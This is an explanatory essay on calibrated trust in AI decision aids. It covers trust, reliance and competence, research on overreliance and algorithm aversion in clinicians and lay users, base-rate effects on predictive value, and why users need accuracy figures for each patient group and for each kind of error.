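# Calibrating trust in AI systems: why users need to know how accurate a system is, and for whom

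## What does it mean to trust an AI system the right amount?

Many professionals now take advice from AI systems but make the final decision themselves. For example, a radiologist reads a scan alongside a program's markings, and a detective gets a list of possible matches for a face on a security camera. These professionals do well only if they follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They rarely know at the time whether it is right, so they rely on how much they trust the system. Trust is *calibrated* when its level matches what the system can do. Engineers and psychologists developed this idea before modern AI, for people who supervise autopilots, ships' navigation and industrial plants.

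Suppose a dermatologist's clinic has a program that classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and so far it has been right for about nine patients in ten. It classifies the next patient's lesion as benign. This patient has dark skin, but most of the photographs the developer used to build and test the program showed light skin, and the developer has published no separate accuracy figure for other skin tones. The nine-in-ten figure is correct, but it may be a poor guide for this patient, and the dermatologist cannot tell that from the screen.

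### Trust, reliance and competence

Much of the research takes its definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes it as the attitude that a system will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Competence is how well the system performs a given task for given cases, measured by its error rates.

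Trust affects how much people rely on a system but does not fully determine it. Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. Time, workload and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on the system. With forty patients waiting, the dermatologist may doubt the program but still accept its "benign" result, because a proper second look takes ten minutes that the clinic does not have. A colleague may think highly of the same program but ignore it, because taking the photograph is a nuisance or because thirty years of practice have made her more confident in her own judgment.

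Experiments also show a gap between trust and reliance. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short written cases each, with ten correct AI recommendations and eleven deliberately wrong ones. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, yet they accepted half of them (374 of 748). They also rejected 16% of the correct ones. This shows that clinicians can trust a recommendation less and still accept it. The 50% acceptance rate doesn't estimate what happens on a ward, because a hospital wouldn't buy an AI that is wrong more than half the time. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI shallow and weak at mathematics, yet relied on it more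 than on human experts whom they trusted more. Asking a chatbot avoids the social difficulties of asking an expert.

Competence needs more than one number. Suppose the dermatologist's program examines 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have skin cancer (the figures are invented).

| | Program flags | Program clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Patients without cancer | 90 | 810 | 900 |

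Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom a test flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Diagnostic specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Overall accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: 890 of 1,000, or 89%. A worthless program that cleared everybody would miss every cancer and still reach 90%, because most patients are healthy. (A doctor holding a single result also wants its predictive value, the chance that this result is right, which depends on how common the disease is.)

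### Calibration, resolution and specificity of trust

Lee and See distinguish three ways to describe how well trust fits a system. One is calibration, the match between a person's level of trust and the system's competence. On a graph of trust against competence, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and undertrust below.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of competence. Someone who trusts an excellent program and a mediocre one almost equally has poor resolution. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which people discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot. When participants never learned the correct answers, a chatbot with a record of arguing for wrong answers persuaded them 48% of the time, and one with a record of arguing for right answers 38%. These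 figures measure reliance rather than trust, but reliance that does not vary between a perfect adviser and a perfectly bad one has no resolution. Once participants got feedback, the chatbot with the wrong record persuaded them 21% of the time and the one with the right record 67%.

The remaining property is specificity, the degree to which trust applies to a particular function or situation instead of the system as a whole. For example, a pilot may trust an autopilot to hold altitude but distrust it on landing. Lee and See also include how people should adjust their trust when a change in context affects what the system can do.

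A new patient can be such a change. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 patients have lighter skin and 200 have darker skin, with cancer equally common in both groups. The program flags 68 of the 80 cancers in lighter-skinned patients, a sensitivity of 85%, and 12 of the 20 in darker-skinned patients, a sensitivity of 60%. A dermatologist who expects it to catch 80% of cancers in every patient is exactly right about the 1,000 patients overall, but too pessimistic about the lighter-skinned patients and much too confident about the darker-skinned ones. The dermatologist might also rank the program correctly against all its competitors. In that case, calibration to the average and resolution are both sound, but specificity of trust is missing. Taking more care with each patient won't fix this, because the dermatologist lacks the group-specific accuracy, meaning the program's performance measured separately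 for each group. Overall accuracy by group would hardly help. If diagnostic specificity is 90% in both groups, overall accuracy is 89.5% for lighter-skinned patients and 87% for darker-skinned patients, a gap few readers would think important.

Clinicians trust AI more for some kinds of patient than for others. In a survey of acute-care clinicians in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), 75% of the 57 respondents trusted AI for stable patients on a ward and 44% trusted it for the critically ill. This difference would show good specificity of trust if AI does worse on very sick patients, but the clinicians may simply be warier when a mistake would do more harm.

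Researchers call the two patterns of poor reliance *misuse* and *disuse*, terms that Lee and See take from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation where its assumptions do not hold. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse, and undertrust to disuse. For a single piece of advice, the corresponding terms are *overreliance*, which means following advice that is wrong, and *underreliance*, which means rejecting advice that is right.

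### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

In the usual experiment, a participant answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively and found no agreement on how to score the result. Ten studies considered only the AI's advice and the participant's final answer, counting a wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance. Another ten also considered the participant's first answer, and two classified the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental.

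An experiment with 223 dermatologists shows that the choice matters a good deal. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked them to classify 24 images of skin lesions, first unaided and then with the output of an AI that was accurately described to the dermatologists as right about 80% of the time. The 5,352 decisions were distributed as follows.

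| Doctor's first answer | AI's advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | 487 | 82 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 543 |
| Right | Right | 2,847 | 6 |

When the AI's advice was wrong, doctors gave a wrong final answer in 625 of 1,115 cases (56%). In 543 of those 625, the doctor was already wrong before seeing the advice. In the other 82, the advice led the doctor to change a right answer to a wrong one. Scoring only the advice and the final answer would make all 625 look like overreliance.

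For this reason, many recent studies score only the cases in which either the person or the AI, but not both, was right at the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines two measures for these cases. When the person's first answer is wrong and the AI's advice is right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the advice. When the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps their answer. The dermatologists scored 10% on relative AI reliance (139 of 1,384) and 86% on relative self-reliance (487 of 569). They were rarely misled, but they also rarely accepted advice that would have corrected them, and their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%. The AI alone was right on 19 of the 24 images, or 79%.

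These two rates don't settle whether the doctors relied on the AI too little, because both judge a choice by how it turned out. Following wrong advice lowers relative self-reliance even when following it was sensible, and rejecting right advice lowers relative AI reliance even when there was good reason to doubt it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of going with the AI when the two disagree, and compare it with the level that an ideally rational decision-maker would choose on the same information. A person above that level overrelies, and a person below it underrelies. They then divide the payoff that the person loses into two parts. Let R be the best payoff attainable from the information, Rᵐ the best attainable by someone who follows the AI exactly as often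 as this person does, and B the payoff the person achieved. R − Rᵐ is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and Rᵐ − B is the loss from following it at the wrong times because the person failed to tell good advice from bad.

The counts for the dermatologists suggest that they lost a lot of accuracy by rejecting correct advice. When either the doctor or the AI was right, but not both, it was the AI 71% of the time, and the doctors switched to its answer 11% of the time. Doctors who couldn't tell good advice from bad would have scored better by always accepting the AI's answer. That assumes a missed cancer and a false alarm are equally bad, which dermatologists don't believe, and the participants judged photographs without seeing patients. Even so, their relative self-reliance of 86% is weaker evidence of good judgement because they seldom changed their answers at all.

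A questionnaire is easier to run than any of this, but it cannot show whether trust is calibrated. If a doctor rates her trust in a program at four out of five and the program is right 79% of the time, we cannot tell whether four is too high, too low or correct, because the two numbers are on different scales. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 studies and found that researchers most commonly compared trust scores for a more reliable system with those for a less reliable one. If people give the more reliable system a higher score, they can tell the two apart, but they may still overtrust both. Wischnewski and colleagues also point out that behaviour is an ambiguous measure of trust, since a person may hand work to a machine just to reduce their workload.

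Trust scores also don't predict behaviour well. Küper and colleagues found that the trust their dermatologists reported accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how far they moved towards the AI's answers. A questionnaire written for one use may do better. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) tested one for AI health advice on 385 people in Britain, and its scores tracked reliance more closely than those of general trust scales. In Küper's study, dermatologists who reported more trust accepted more of the AI's correct advice but were also less likely to resist its wrong advice, so raising trust across the board can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

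### The case against trust as a target

Some researchers think calibrated trust is too narrow an aim. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The tool is correct about the length, but the path has no shelter, and the hiker who follows the advice slips in the rain and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust was well placed, but the decision was still bad because path length was the wrong thing to ask about.

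Benk and Sokol base their argument on decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, one can list the options, the possible states of the world and their consequences. In a large-world problem one cannot, and the goals may also be unclear. Calibration needs a correct answer to check the system against, a stable benchmark and a fixed set of options. Large-world problems lack all three, and an AI's advice may even change what its user wants. Benk and Sokol add that delegating to an adviser is only one way to handle uncertainty; one can also follow a rule, or take a small step and reassess. Asking only whether to trust the AI skips the question of whether to delegate at all. They consider the framework of Guo and colleagues sound only for problems where someone has already settled these matters, and they say that researchers have applied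 calibration to medical diagnosis, among other fields, without examining its assumptions.

Benk and Sokol concede that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and part of medicine is well defined. A biopsy can show whether a lesion is malignant, so one can count how many malignant lesions a program misses in patients with darker skin. The hiker's mistake also looks a lot like poor specificity of trust, because the tool was competent at measuring distance but the hiker trusted it to choose a safe route. Even the choice to delegate depends on knowing what the delegate is good at and how good it is.

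That reply works for the dermatologist's question of whether the lesion is cancer, but not for the decision that follows. No accuracy figure can settle whether to operate on a frail patient of 88, because that depends on what the patient wants from the years left, which the patient may not know until they have talked it over.

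## How do people come to trust or distrust an automated system?

A dermatologist who starts using a new lesion classifier may have read the developer's brochure or heard a colleague praise it, and she will soon see some of its answers. Lee and See describe how people use such information to decide how much to trust a system, and how that trust changes with use.

### What people base their trust on

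Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base their trust in an automated system. Performance is what the system does, including how often it errs. Process is how it works, for example by comparing a lesion's colour and border with those in thousands of labelled photographs. Purpose is why its designers built it. A program meant to help family doctors decide whom to refer may suit a specialist badly, even if it does that job well. People also infer one kind from another, as when a doctor who knows what a program is for guesses how well it performs. Trust based on only one kind tends to be fragile.

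People process information about an automated system in three ways. In analytic processing, they work through the evidence, for example by using error rates to estimate whether following the system's advice will be worthwhile. Analogical processing takes less effort, because people judge a system by its category, by a rule or by what others say about it. Lee and See cite an experiment on warning systems in which false alarms made people respond more slowly, but a rumour that false alarms were rare counteracted the effect. In affective processing, people respond emotionally. After a plant moved its controls to computers, one boiler operator felt uneasy without the sounds, colours and smells that used to show how the boiler was running.

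Lee and See think that feelings influence reasoning more than reasoning influences feelings, so accurate information alone won't produce appropriate trust. Their evidence comes mostly from gambling tasks with brain-damaged patients and from research on trust between people, so it is weaker for automation.

### How use changes trust

Someone who distrusts a system tends not to use it, sees little of what it can do, and so has no reason to trust it more. How much they can still see without using it depends on the system. A program that marks suspicious lesions on a screen shows its marks even to a doctor who ignores them, but an automatic pump controller shows nothing once the operator has switched to manual control. Lee and See suggest that this is one reason trust doesn't fully recover after a faulty controller improves.

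Overtrust can also sustain itself. People monitor a system less when they trust it, so they miss some of its errors and their trust keeps growing. Small initial differences can therefore become large. If one operator is slightly more willing to try the automation than another, the first may come to rely on it entirely while the second returns to manual control permanently.

People monitor automation less well when they have other work to do. In experiments that Lee and See review, people with several tasks often missed the failures of a highly reliable system, and experienced pilots did no better. People whose only task was to watch the automation caught almost every failure. Giving the monitoring task back to participants for ten minutes substantially improved their detection of later failures.

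### Experiments on simulated plants

Much of this account comes from experiments with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised, cooler milk goes back through the heater, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator tries to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible and can run the pump by hand or leave it on automatic.

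Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, gave operators pumps with various faults and asked them to rate their trust. The ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's output. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and took over when they didn't. Distrust in one function of a component spread to its other functions but not to an independent component. It is good for distrust to be this specific, but the plant made it easy because operators can see that a pump and a heater are different machines. It is harder with a lesion classifier, which has no visible part that handles darker skin.

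In his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992), later the co-author of Lee and See's review, ran four experiments on a similar plant with three automatic controllers. A fault lowered trust over several trials instead of all at once, and trust also took time to recover. Lee and See describe this inertia with a first-order differential equation. In its simplest form,

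dT/dt = (T* − T)/τ,

where T is the operator's present trust, T* is the level at which trust would settle if the machine went on behaving as it does now, and τ is the time constant. The gap between T and T* shrinks exponentially, and about 37% of it remains after a time τ. An operator with a large τ still trusts a machine for some time after it has broken down, and still distrusts it for some time after its repair.

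The operators' choices depended on both their trust and their self-confidence, which they rated by how well they thought they could control the plant by hand. They tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust low, and automatic control in the opposite case. A model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much the operators used the automatic controllers. These figures are not directly comparable with the 6% that Küper and colleagues found for trust among dermatologists, because Lee's model used repeated trials with the same operators and allowed for their individual habits, while the 6% comes from comparing different doctors by their trust alone.

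Trust depends on the kind of fault as well as its size. According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large fault that produced a constant error. When a fault persists, trust declines until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. People will even rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

Some of these findings have not held up well. Muir had expected trust in a machine to develop as it does between people, starting with the predictability of its actions, then its general dependability, and finally faith that it will cope with new situations. Muir and Moray found the reverse, with faith the best predictor of overall trust at the start. Lee and See attribute this to operators having read a description of the automation's purpose before they saw it work. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in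 Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the experiment with twelve male students in Japan and found that dependability was generally the best predictor throughout. Dependability was also the best predictor in a driving simulator and in a second version of the plant experiment. In her plant, the type of fault had only a small effect on trust, and trust could recover once the machine ran without errors. Samples this small can't settle the order in which trust develops, but the link between trust and perceived competence is better supported.

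### Why people abandon some algorithms and prefer others

Plant operators expect faults, but other users may expect a machine to be almost perfect and can lose trust in it after a few errors. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain with help from an automated aid. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve it, so explaining errors can correct undertrust in a good system but also cause overtrust in a bad one.

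The best-known experiments on this reaction are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In one, 361 people played a business school admissions officer and predicted how well real students had done. Before the main task, a quarter of them watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results. Another quarter made the forecasts themselves, a third quarter saw both their own and the model's, and the rest saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at one dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

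The model was more accurate than the people in this study and in four others, which had between 206 and 1,036 participants. Yet people who had watched it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and attribute it to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

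In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people followed the same kind of advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. In six experiments, people received advice after estimating quantities from a picture or forecasting the popularity of songs or romantic attraction.

The results are compatible because the situations differed. Some of Dietvorst's participants had watched the model make mistakes, and they chose it less often than those who never saw its forecasts. Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of another person's. This can't fully explain the difference, because Dietvorst and colleagues also found aversion when the alternative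 was an anonymous stranger's forecasts. Dietvorst's participants also had to use the model for all ten forecasts or none, while people taking advice can adjust their estimates partway toward it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same team, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

Expertise, like confidence in one's own estimate, makes people less willing to rely on an algorithm. Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. A doctor reading a scan is an expert, compares the program's answer with her own, and sooner or later sees the program fail. All three conditions favour aversion. Consistent with this, the dermatologists in Küper's study rarely switched to the AI's answer when it was right and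 they were wrong.

People's attitudes to algorithms vary. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) found that people were about equally divided when given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many shifted towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their preference.

A 2015 review by Hoff and Bashir, which Jieun Lee summarises, sorts the influences on trust into three layers. *Dispositional* trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality. *Situational* trust depends on the circumstances, such as workload and risk, and on the person's state, such as mood and self-confidence. *Learned* trust comes from knowledge of the system. Part of it forms before first use, from the system's reputation or experience with similar products, and the rest develops as the user sees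 the system perform.

People who are strongly disposed to trust can still be careful users. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

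### Does experience correct trust?

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether users learn from experience that a system is bad, as they would if their trust closely followed its performance. They recruited physicians online for two experiments. In the first, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

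The labels were meaningless. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the correct rating to be 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. In the second experiment, 118 other physicians did the same task with a useless drug. In that experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

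| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Drug works: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Drug useless: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Drug useless: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments the physicians treated the "highly sensitive" patients much more often and thought that the drug worked better for them. When the drug worked, the physicians withheld it from 44% of the other patients. After seeing all 60 outcomes in the first experiment, they rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Vinas and colleagues found no sign that those who rated it lower were less influenced by its labels.

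The physicians' own decisions helped to hide the AI's error. With the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them received the drug. A physician who compared recovery rates by label would have seen a difference that seemed to confirm the AI's labels. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare the labels separately among treated and untreated patients.

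Even that comparison gave each physician only weak evidence. The average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With numbers that small, the recovery rates of two identical groups will often differ by chance by 14 percentage points or more. If physicians began with good reason to believe the AI, they could reasonably have kept some of that belief. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been sensible, because the disease was unfamiliar and the label was the only information about each patient. They had not told the physicians whether anyone had validated the AI.

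The ratings of the useless drug are harder to justify. Among patients labelled less sensitive, the average physician treated about 11 and left 19 untreated, and both groups recovered at the same rate, yet the physicians rated the drug at 47. Some may have misunderstood the question and given the share of treated patients who recovered, since the ratings for the "highly sensitive" patients are close to 70 in both experiments. But that wouldn't explain why ratings differed between the labels.

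The experiments don't show that physicians defer to AI in particular, because no group received the same labels from a human expert or another source. In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public made the same mistakes when the researchers didn't present the labels as an AI's work. Küper's dermatologists, by contrast, mostly kept to their own answers, a difference that fits what John Lee found about self-confidence. They had their own diagnoses to defend, while the physicians in these experiments had no clinical experience of the disease because it was invented.

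People can learn from feedback when it shows directly whether advice was right. In the chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who learned the correct answers began to resist the chatbot with the bad record. The physicians in Vinas's experiment learned only whether each patient recovered, and had to work out what that implied about the label. Clinical practice usually provides less feedback than either experiment. Suppose a dermatologist accepts a wrong "benign" result and sends the patient home without a biopsy. She may not hear of the cancer for months, or may never hear of it if the patient goes to another hospital.

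## Why does a user need to know where a system errs, and not only how often?

A dermatologist who seldom hears about missed cancers needs someone to tell her which patients her program misdiagnoses. How useful that knowledge is depends on how she decides when to follow the program's advice.

### A rule for following advice

Suppose the system is right with probability p on some kind of case, and a clinician working alone is right with probability q. If she knows nothing else, she should follow the system on that kind of case when p is larger than q, and keep her own answer when it is smaller. Her choice matters only when exactly one of them is right. The cases both get right count equally towards p and q, so the share only the system gets right exceeds the share only the clinician gets right by p − q. The rule holds even if both tend to fail on the same difficult cases.

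The worse a mistake would be, the more accurate a model must be to be worth using. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) considers someone deciding whether to give a question to a language model. If a right answer gains one unit, a wrong answer loses α units, and not using the model gains nothing, then using it is better on average when the chance of a right answer exceeds α/(1 + α). For example, when a wrong answer loses nine times as much as a right answer gains, the model must be right more than 90% of the time.

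A clinician has to give some answer, so she compares the harm from the system's mistakes with the harm from her own. Suppose ten of 100 patients have cancer (the figures in this example and the next are invented). The system misses one cancer and raises 34 false alarms, so it is right about 65 patients. The clinician misses four and raises 16 false alarms, so she is right about 80. Following the system would prevent three missed cancers but cause 18 more false alarms. If she thinks a missed cancer is more than six times as bad as a needless biopsy, she should follow the system even though it is less accurate.

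### One tool, two groups of patients

Suppose again that all mistakes are equally bad. A tool is 95% accurate for group A, which makes up 90% of patients, and 65% accurate for group B, the other 10%, so its overall accuracy is 92%. The clinician alone is 80% accurate for both groups. The table gives the number of right answers for 1,000 patients.

| | Group A (900) | Group B (100) | All patients |
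|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 720 | 80 | 800 (80%) |
| Always follow the tool | 855 | 65 | 920 (92%) |
| Follow it for group A only | 855 | 80 | 935 (93.5%) |

Following the tool selectively, rather than for everyone, helps only group B, where accuracy rises from 65% to 80%. A clinician who knows only that the tool is 92% accurate overall compares that with her own 80% and follows it for everyone. That is her best choice given what she knows, but it leaves patients in group B worse off than they would be without the tool.

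General caution doesn't help, because if she rejects the tool's advice for 100 patients picked at random, she can expect about 908 right answers, fewer than if she had always followed it. If she instead rejects it for the 100 patients in group B, she gets 935.

The 92% also depends on who comes to the clinic. At a clinic where half the patients belong to group B, the same tool is right 80% of the time, no better than the clinician alone. A clinician there who follows the tool only for group A is right 87.5% of the time. Software engineers call the mix of cases that a system meets in use its operational profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that a reliability figure means little without an operational profile, because two people running the same program can meet its faults at very different rates. It cites a classic study of nine large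 IBM products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use.

A tool can be less accurate for one group and still be worth following for both. If the tool were 85% accurate for group B, it would still be more accurate than the clinician, and she should follow it for everyone unless she had some other reason to doubt it. So she also needs to know her own accuracy for each group. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) describes a bird identification experiment in which the AI was far more accurate than many participants, so relying on it was a good strategy overall.

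The example leaves out a lot, most importantly the evidence in each case. The clinician's certainty may vary from lesion to lesion, and so may the tool's confidence score. If her errors and the tool's are independent, the tool is right in 83% of their disagreements about group A, so following it there would be a mistake about one time in six. In group B, it is right in 32% of their disagreements. If she could always tell which of them was right, her overall accuracy would be 98.4%. Knowing the group raises it from 92% to 93.5%, so most of the possible improvement has to come from evidence about the individual patient.

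Every patient also belongs to many groups. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that one can compare a doctor with a system across the whole population, the local community, a legally protected group or everyone with a particular disease. These comparisons may give different results, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one. Narrower groups resemble the patient more closely but contain fewer people, so their accuracy figures are less certain.

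### Why a positive result means more in some groups than in others

A tool can mislead someone who ignores how common the disease is, even if its sensitivity and diagnostic specificity are the same in every group. For example, the lesion classifier from the first section flags 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy patients, and we can apply it to three groups of 1,000 people.

| Patients with cancer | Correct flags | False flags | Chance of cancer if flagged | Chance of cancer if cleared |
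|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 300 | 240 | 70 | 77% | 8.7% |

The fourth column is the positive predictive value. If π is the share of the group with the disease,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − diagnostic specificity) × (1 − π)).

The numerator counts the sick people the tool flags, and the denominator counts everyone it flags. When the disease is rare, even a small rate of false alarms among the many healthy people produces far more false flags than correct ones. Overall accuracy barely reflects this effect, staying between 87% and 90% in all three groups.

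A dermatologist who learns at a specialist clinic that about half the system's flags are correct will be badly wrong if she expects the same among young adults at a screening day, where a flag has a 7% chance of being right. She will also be too relaxed about a "benign" result in a high-risk group, where one cleared patient in twelve has cancer. Even the young adults' flags may deserve a biopsy, though. Acting on all of them means 99 needless biopsies to find eight cancers, which is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about twelve times as bad as a needless biopsy.

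People tend to overlook how common a condition is when they interpret a test result, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) cites research in which physicians, patients and journalists all misread health statistics without noticing, and evidence that people do better with counts than with probabilities. "Eight of these 107 flagged patients have cancer" is easier to use than a sensitivity, a specificity and a disease rate that the reader must combine.

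### Errors that people can learn to predict

Users who have no accuracy figures for each kind of case may still work out where a system fails, if its errors follow a pattern they can learn. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test of this. The paper uses *error boundary* for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong, and *mental model* for a person's idea of where that line is.

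Online workers played a game in which objects moved along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. A worker could accept Marvin's judgement, gaining four cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that found the correct answer but paid nothing. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only when Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. The researchers had decided at random what counted as defective, so workers couldn't rely on expertise and could make money only by learning when Marvin failed.

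In one version Marvin always failed on small circles. One worker soon learned to override it on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes in about the first 45 rounds, before she realised that colour didn't matter.

Bansal and colleagues varied two properties of the error boundary, with 25 workers in each condition. One was *parsimony*, or how briefly the boundary can be described. Workers scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on either of two, such as red squares and small circles. The other was the number of visible features on each object. Scores generally fell as this number rose, because workers had more patterns to consider.

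A *non-stochastic* boundary cleanly separates errors from successes. When Marvin erred only on objects that fitted the description, workers learned to choose correctly, even if it sometimes got those objects right. But when it erred on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, the share of workers who chose correctly stayed close to half. The payoffs may partly explain this. In this condition, accepting Marvin's judgement of an object that didn't fit earned only one cent on average, so workers had little to gain from learning. The samples were also small, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers.

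The tool in the two-group example has an error boundary that is easy to describe but hard to notice. It is less accurate for group B, but it makes errors in both groups, on 5% of group A and 35% of group B. If the clinician learned the true diagnosis of 20 patients from each group, she could expect to find one error in group A and seven in group B. She would probably notice the difference if she kept a separate count for each group, but she doesn't get regular feedback, whereas Marvin's users got it after every round.

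Later work supports the value of a good mental model. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a study in which researchers planted failures in the AI players of a battle game. One AI stopped fighting if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. People who understood the flaw knew when not to use the AI, and they could also lure the enemy elsewhere to prevent the failure. The paper suggests that a simpler, less capable AI may make a better partner than a more capable one whose behaviour is hard to predict. That can be true only if the user does better than the more capable system on some kinds of case. Otherwise, the user does best by always following that system, however irregular its errors are.

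People use language models for so many tasks that it is harder to predict where the models will err. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements, across 79 kinds of task, in which people saw how a model had answered one question and then estimated its chance of answering another correctly. They used these judgements to build a statistical model of how people generalise, and compared its predictions with the real answers of eight language models. When a mistake counted no more than a success, people's expectations fitted GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, better than any other model. Their expectations fitted GPT-4 worst when the user needed 99% confidence, although all eight models scored nearly the same, between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from zero to one.

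Those models are now several generations old, but an example from Vafa and colleagues doesn't depend on them. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which most people would think is easier. The second model matches or beats the first on every question, but a user who decides it is good at all mathematics will give it questions it can't answer, and may get a larger share of wrong answers from it than from the first. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes, in economic terms, that a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if users can't find the areas where it is reliable.

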